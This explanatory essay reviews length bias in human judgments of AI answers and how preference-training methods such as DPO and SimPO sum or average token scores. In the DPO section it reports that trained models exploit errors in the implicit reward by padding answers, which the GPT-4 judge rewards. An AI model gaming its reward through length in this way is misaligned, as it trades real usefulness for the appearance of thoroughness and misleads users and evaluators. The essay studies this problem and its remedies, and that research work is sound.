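Readers who can't check every claim may instead use length as a cue, assuming that the longer answer took more effort or covered more ground. The lawyers' behaviour suggests this, since they seemed to care which output was longer but not by how much. Similarly, votes on Search Arena rose with the number of citations that supported the claims attached to them (a coefficient of 0.285), but almost as much with the number of irrelevant ones (0.273). Users seem to have rewarded the appearance of thorough sourcing. Bharadwaj and colleagues, by contrast, told their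 participants to read closely and required a written reason for every choice, which should have made them less likely to rely on a superficial cue. I expect both explanations to be true of different readers, or of the same reader depending on how busy they are.

Text also stays on the page, whereas a film clip or a spell in cold water is over by the time people judge it. Spoken answers offer a partial test, because a longer answer takes more time to play. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people rate 100 pairs of answers, some by reading the text and others by listening to a synthetic voice. Listeners had to hear each answer in full before they could replay it.

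Longer answers got higher ratings from both readers and listeners. For the same increase in length, ratings rose by 4.92 points on a 100-point scale among readers and by 3.52 among listeners, a difference that was barely significant (p = .045). Keeping the words in view may therefore strengthen the effect, but most of it remains when people only hear the answer. Broukhim and colleagues also found that the second answer got higher ratings than the first, equally in both groups.

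Another difference is that participants in the film experiments reported how an experience had felt, while people rating an answer decide how useful it is. An answer is also something to keep, which makes it more like the coin sequences described as pots of money than like a film of penguins. The smaller effect for factual questions fits this explanation, since a longer answer is of little extra use to someone who wants a date. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by asking people to judge the same answers once for usefulness and once for how pleasant they were to read.

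Duration neglect could even add to the preference for long answers. The time it takes to read a long answer is a drawback. A reader who gives little weight to that time, but counts what the answer contained, will overrate long answers. This is speculation, but it means the two findings need not conflict.

The last possible explanation is side-by-side comparison, which increased the weight of duration in the experiments with unpleasant sounds. The lawyers also scored some outputs separately against a list of criteria. The higher-quality output, nearly always the longer one, got the higher score in 54.2% of pairs, whereas lawyers preferred it in 66.9% of direct comparisons. The gap is in the expected direction, but it can't be attributed to comparison alone, because the criteria also told lawyers what to look for and quality differed along with length.

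### Lengthening a bad answer

Making a bad answer longer would help decide between these accounts. If readers add up the value of what they read, extra length should raise their rating of a good answer and lower their rating of a bad one. If length has an additive effect, like the one Schreiber and Kahneman found for sounds, it should raise both ratings equally. If readers neglect length, it should change neither rating.

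Suppose the question is how to deal with stress, and each answer is a list of short tips. Good answers contain only sound tips and bad answers only harmful ones. People choose between three tips and six of the same kind. If a sound tip is worth 0.3 and a harmful one −0.3, the rules predict these shares for the longer list:

| How readers score an answer | Six good tips over three | Six bad tips over three |
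|---|---|---|
| Sum | 71% | 29% |
| Average, plus 0.3 per tip | 71% | 71% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

The test would also help to distinguish readers who want useful information, who should reject the longer list of harmful tips, from readers who take length as a sign of effort, who should accept it. The harm has to be obvious, because someone who mistakes bad advice for good will favour six bad tips even while adding up their value consistently, and will look like a reader with an additive preference for length.

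No study seems to have run this test in full. In the closest, *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) produced answers of about 50 and about 100 words to 40 general questions, at six levels of quality. Crowd workers, a smaller group of experts, and the models GPT-4 and Claude-1 compared them. The results are Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%. The table gives the longer version's lead over the shorter one for each answer.

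| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 121 | 133 | 386 | 268 |
| One minor factual error | 72 | 173 | 427 | 268 |
| Several minor factual errors | 80 | 151 | 355 | 291 |
| Several major factual errors | 88 | 60 | 151 | 197 |
| Spelling errors | 100 | 152 | 389 | 285 |
| Grammatical errors | 94 | 253 | 189 | 242 |

The longer version was rated higher in every cell. This looks like an additive effect, especially among the crowd workers, for whom the gain from length hardly changed with answer quality. The smaller gains for answers with major errors look more like summing. Crowd workers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones (1025 against 970), while experts rated them lower (892 against 1029).

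However, the long and short versions contained about the same number of factual errors. An answer with three major errors in 50 words became one with three major errors in 100 words, so the extra text was mostly sound. Readers who add up value should prefer the longer version, and so should readers who average, because errors make up a smaller share of it. Only the gain for correct answers counts against pure averaging, and the longer versions of those answers may just have been more complete.

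The table has two other limitations. The scoring criteria included the level of detail, which encourages a preference for longer answers. The experts also judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so the gains based on their judgments are too noisy to compare across rows. Wu and Aji discuss the preference for longer text in general, but they published no test of whether it depends on quality.

In their maths experiment, Fein and colleagues lengthened the correct answers but not the incorrect ones. When a newer reward model gives a verbose correct answer a lower score, it might therefore be penalising length in all answers or only in correct ones. Lengthening the incorrect answers too would show which, and it would take little extra work because the problems and rewriting instructions already exist.

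The padded answers of Bharadwaj and colleagues are further evidence about human preferences, because padding is neither good content nor bad. If people gave longer answers a fixed bonus, they would have preferred the padded version more than half the time. They preferred it about a third of the time, so length alone did not make an answer more appealing, at least among people who had to explain their choices.

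## How language-model training adds or averages over tokens and turns

A standard reward model scores a whole answer as a segment of length one, in Knox and colleagues' terms, so it doesn't sum rewards over the answer's length. Summing comes later, when developers train the language model itself.

### From one score to a sum over tokens

In the classical procedure, reinforcement learning trains the language model to earn a high score without moving too far from the reference model, which is usually the model it started as. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, training maximises the average of

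$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ gives the trained model's probabilities and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the reference model's. The second term penalises the trained model for giving an answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. A language model writes one token at a time, so an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the penalty is a sum over tokens even though the reward is not.

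Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. The model that maximises the objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts the remaining term, called the implicit reward, into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model to fit the labels. If an answer has $n$ tokens and $\ell_t$ is the log-probability ratio of token $t$, its implicit reward is

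$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell_t = \beta\, n\, \bar\ell$$

An answer's score is $\beta$ times the sum of its tokens' log-probability ratios. That sum equals the mean ratio times the number of tokens, just as a summed return equals the mean reward times the number of steps. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of each token by 0.05 on average, both in a 100-token answer and in a 200-token answer. The short answer scores 0.5 and the long one 1.0, so the predicted probability that people choose the long answer is 62%. If training has instead lowered each token's log-probability by 0.05 on average, that probability is 38%.

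DPO sums over tokens because of the rules of probability, not because it assumes that raters add up the quality of each token. It can represent any set of scores for whole answers. If people like two answers equally and one is twice as long, the fitted model only needs a mean log-ratio per token half as large in the longer one. The sum can still affect which solution training finds, since the same small change to every token moves the score of a long answer further. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) claims to prove that DPO's training process is sensitive to length, and reports that a modified version wrote answers 10% to 40% shorter and performed better.

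### Subtracting a penalty for length

DPO can greatly exaggerate a small preference for length. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained models on two sets of human comparisons. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summary data. The DPO models' answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range in the data.

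Park and colleagues then computed the implicit reward for answers from the dataset and for answers the trained model had written. The reward had little or no correlation with length for the dataset answers, but length explained between 30% and 46% of its variance for the model's answers. They conclude that the model exploits errors in the implicit reward on text unlike its training data, much as a model can exploit a separate reward model.

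Some of the correlation between length and implicit reward would arise anyway, because the trained model tends to pick tokens that training has made more likely. The expected log-ratio of its next token is therefore never negative, and the total tends to grow with the answer's length. This does not explain why the answers became longer.

As a remedy, Park and colleagues subtract $\alpha$ from the reward for each token. Repeating the derivation with this penalty gives the following probability that people prefer the winning answer $y_w$ to the losing answer $y_l$:

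$$\sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \alpha\,(n_w - n_l)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The plus sign looks like a bonus for long answers, but it has the opposite effect on what the model learns. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the winner is 50 tokens longer, the last term contributes 0.5, and the formula predicts a 62% chance of the correct choice before the language model has changed at all. The model has less left to learn from that pair. If the winner is 50 tokens shorter, the model starts at 38% and has to change more.

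This has the same form as the additive duration effect. If raters judge quality and then add a fixed bonus for every token, setting $\alpha$ to the size of that bonus keeps the language model from learning it. However, Park and colleagues chose $\alpha$ themselves rather than estimating it from the comparisons, so a value that works well need not match any bonus that raters give.

GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with the preferred ones in the data. At the same $\beta$, the penalty shortened answers a lot without a significant change in win rate. A developer can also shorten answers by raising $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to the reference model. Penalised models at a lower $\beta$ had win rates nearly 20% higher for dialogue and nearly 15% higher for summaries than models at a high $\beta$ that wrote answers of about the same length.

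The standard DPO model's win rate peaked within the first tenth of a pass through the dialogue data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. The model trained with the penalty kept improving for two full passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that standard DPO quickly learns to write longer answers, which do better with the GPT-4 judge, and then fails to learn subtler features of a good answer.

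### Dividing by length

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference model and scored each answer by its average token log-probability:

$$\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

They also required the preferred answer to score higher than the other by a fixed margin. They argue that average log-likelihood is roughly what guides a model when it generates text, and they averaged so that training would improve the same quantity. This reason is unrelated to how people judge text. DPO often fails to improve average log-likelihood in this way: among training pairs that its implicit reward ranked correctly, almost half had a lower average log-likelihood for the preferred answer than for the rejected one.

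Without a reference model, a plain sum also usually gives a longer answer a lower total at the start of training, because log-probabilities are never positive. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a 100-token answer totals −100 and a 200-token answer totals −200. If people prefer the longer answer, training has to raise its average log-probability above −0.5 to give it the higher total, unless the shorter answer becomes less likely. That means raising a typical token's probability from 37% to more than 61%.

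In imitation learning, an always-negative reward led agents to stop early. Here it leads to long answers, because training adjusts the scores themselves to fit the labels. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length, the model wrote long, repetitive text. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% in one setup and from 32.1% to 19.1% in another. Removing the margin instead lowered the win rates less, to 16.8% and 30.9%.

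The SimPO paper also reports the correlation between an answer's length and its average log-likelihood, which was .82 for SimPO without division by length, .59 for DPO and .34 for full SimPO. DPO falls in between because it subtracts the reference model's total log-likelihoods, which are also low for long answers, and this removes part of the length effect. The correlation is a poor guide to how long a model's answers will be, though, since DPO's were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

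SimPO beat DPO on length-controlled win rate in all four of the main setups. But as *RainbowPO* points out, SimPO adds a margin and drops the reference model as well as dividing by length. SimPO without the division is not a fair stand-in for DPO either, because it lacks both the division and the reference model, either of which could correct for length.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) allows a closer comparison. Its method keeps the reference model and uses data in which people recorded how strongly they preferred the better answer, with a larger margin required for a stronger preference. Some versions also divide the score by a learned scale for each prompt, meant to reflect how uncertain that prompt's comparisons are. The table gives win rates against standard DPO on 800 prompts for a Llama model with 8 billion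 parameters. Every version in the table uses the margins.

| Log-ratios combined by | Same scale for all prompts | Learned scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 54.8% | 55.8% |
| Average | 56.6% | 65.3% |

Dividing by length added less than 2 points when the scale was fixed and more than 9 when it was learned. Each figure is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the smaller gain could easily be chance. The judge was a reward model, and each result comes from a single training run. Even so, the figures suggest that dividing by length may do little by itself.

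A proposition in the same paper suggests why averaging and the learned scale might work well together. It concerns two prompts whose preferred answers lead by the same amount per token. Answers to the first prompt vary widely in length, while answers to the second are all close to the average length. With a sum, the total lead varies more for the first prompt, and the program treats this as extra uncertainty although the preferences do not differ. Averaging removes this artefact. The proof covers a deliberately simple case, and Khorasani and colleagues do not claim that their scale recovers the real disagreement among raters.

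SimPO's advantage over DPO is also less certain than the original results suggest. Khorasani and colleagues measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval of 15.3% for SimPO and 16.4% for DPO. However, they did not tune every earlier method exhaustively, and Meng and colleagues had found tuning crucial.

### Ending a bad answer early

Averaging may also create a shortcut. *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) starts from the conjecture that a language model becomes more confident per token as a coherent answer goes on, because the earlier text makes later words easier to predict. Training has to lower the score of rejected answers. If that score is an average over tokens, cutting off the easy later tokens lowers it without changing the rest of the answer.

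Suppose the first 50 tokens of a rejected answer have a log-probability of −2 each and the next 50 have −1 each. The average is −1.5 for the whole answer and −2 for the first half alone, so with $\beta = 2$, removing the second half increases the preferred answer's lead by 1. If the log-probabilities are summed instead, the same cut reduces the lead, because the rejected answer's total rises from −150 to −100.

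During training, however, the rejected answer is a fixed piece of text, so the model cannot shorten it. It can only change the probability of each token, including the end-of-sequence token that stops the answer. Making the words of a rejected answer less likely makes other tokens more likely, possibly including the end-of-sequence token. The model could then learn to stop early when it writes something similar. This is a plausible explanation of how the formula could lead to the behaviour, but it needs its own evidence.

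The evidence for the conjecture itself is also indirect. Gupta and colleagues show that longer answers in a large dataset have lower average uncertainty under two base models. But this compares different answers, and the long ones may be more predictable throughout, so it does not establish that a given answer becomes more predictable as it grows.

REFA penalises the probability of the end-of-sequence token in proportion to how much shorter an answer is than the longest answer to the same prompt. With the penalty, REFA's main version reached length-controlled win rates of 22.8% and 25.6% on two base models, compared with 21.5% and 22.0% for SimPO. This gain does not prove that SimPO had been cutting bad answers short, because REFA also learns from several answers per prompt instead of two, which could account for the difference. Raising the penalty lengthened the answers, and a moderate penalty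 worked best.

### When shorter is the label

Researchers who want shorter text can base preferences entirely on length. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. They sampled 16 solutions to each maths problem and kept only the problems that the model solved every time. They then labelled the shortest solution as preferred and the longest as rejected, without any human judgment.

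The table compares several methods of training the same 7-billion-parameter model. It gives the average number of tokens per solution on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, which has easier problems.

| Training method | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,223 | 1,677 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3,844 | 805 |
| DPO | 2,823 | 1,059 |
| SimPO | 3,750 | 1,687 |
| ORPO | 3,137 | 988 |
| LCPO | 2,033 | 796 |

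Hong and colleagues' own method, LCPO, adds a term to offset the effect of ordinary likelihood training on the preference signal. With about 800 training examples, it roughly halved the length of the solutions. Accuracy fell from 92.2% to 91.4% on MATH-500 and rose from 91.8% to 93.0% on GSM8K.

DPO adds over tokens and shortened the solutions by about a third. SimPO averages over tokens and shortened them by 11% on the harder problems and not at all on the easier ones, possibly because dividing by length hides the difference that the labels express. ORPO also scores answers with an average, but it shortened the easier solutions more than DPO did. This may be because its training also teaches the model to reproduce the preferred answer, and ordinary fine-tuning alone halved the length on GSM8K. Hong and colleagues attribute the unstable results of DPO and SimPO to their dependence on well-chosen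 settings when training data are limited.

### Rewards for tokens and turns

The closest counterpart to learning step rewards from clips is learning a reward for every token. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) does this from preferences between whole texts, so its method needs a rule for combining token rewards into a score for each text. A sum of positive rewards would favour longer texts, so the paper considers an average, a soft maximum and a soft minimum as alternatives. It multiplies the average by the typical length of a text, which keeps the scores on the same scale as a sum without changing how the average ranks the texts.

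A soft maximum is a smooth formula in which the best token dominates, much like the peak in the peak-end rule. It does not remove length entirely. In its usual form, the soft maximum of $n$ equal rewards $r$ is

$$\tau \ln \sum_{t=1}^{n} e^{r/\tau} = r + \tau \ln n$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly the best token dominates. Doubling the length adds about $0.69\,\tau$ whether the text is good or bad. A soft minimum, in which the worst token dominates, subtracts the same amount.

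Agent runs raise the problem of unequal trajectories more directly, because each turn involves an action and a result. DPO depends on $Z(x)$ cancelling, which it does when both answers follow the same prompt. Two agent runs begin with the same task but soon reach different states as their tools return different results, and each state can have its own constant, so the constants may not cancel. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, replace the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model with one that limits shifts in the agent's overall pattern of visited states and chosen actions. This makes the constant independent of the current state. They also add length normalisation to the Bradley-Terry model because preferred and rejected runs differ in length. They report better results on three agent datasets, but these results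 alone do not isolate the benefit of normalisation, because the method makes both changes.

A plain average also does not account for the time and money that extra turns take. If two runs both finish the task, a user who has to wait and pay for each turn would prefer the shorter one.

### How far the parallel holds

A token's log-probability ratio measures how much more or less likely training has made that token, which can be very different from how good the token is, as a step reward is supposed to describe. A common word may gain probability because it suits the style of the preferred answers, while a crucial fact may gain almost none because the model already gave it a high probability. Nobody has judged the tokens one by one, so the mean ratio is not the average of a rater's momentary judgments.

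Zero reward also has a different meaning in DPO. With step rewards, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the predicted preferences between segments of equal length, so comparisons of such segments can't determine where zero lies. Averaging rewards over steps causes the same problem even when lengths differ. In DPO, a developer can't add a constant to every log-ratio, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one. A log-ratio of zero means that the model gives a token the same probability as the reference model does, not that a reader would be indifferent to one more token. A language model stops when it produces the end-of-sequence token, whose probability it learns along with the others, rather than by comparing the next token's reward with zero.

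Good results from dividing by length are therefore not evidence that raters average. In two of Meng and colleagues' four setups, a ranking model called PairRM chose the preferred answers, and GPT-4 models judged the results. Averaging could help there because it suits the way models generate text or makes training more stable, regardless of which answers people would have preferred.

Meng and colleagues also found that SimPO's scores agreed with held-out preference labels more often than DPO's did. This comparison tests the two rules as descriptions of choice more directly, but other differences between the methods could also affect the result. A cleaner comparison would keep the reference model, score answers by $n^a\,\bar\ell$ and vary only $a$, which is 1 for DPO and 0 for a full average. Even then, the exponent that trains the best language model could differ from the one that describes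 how raters weigh length.
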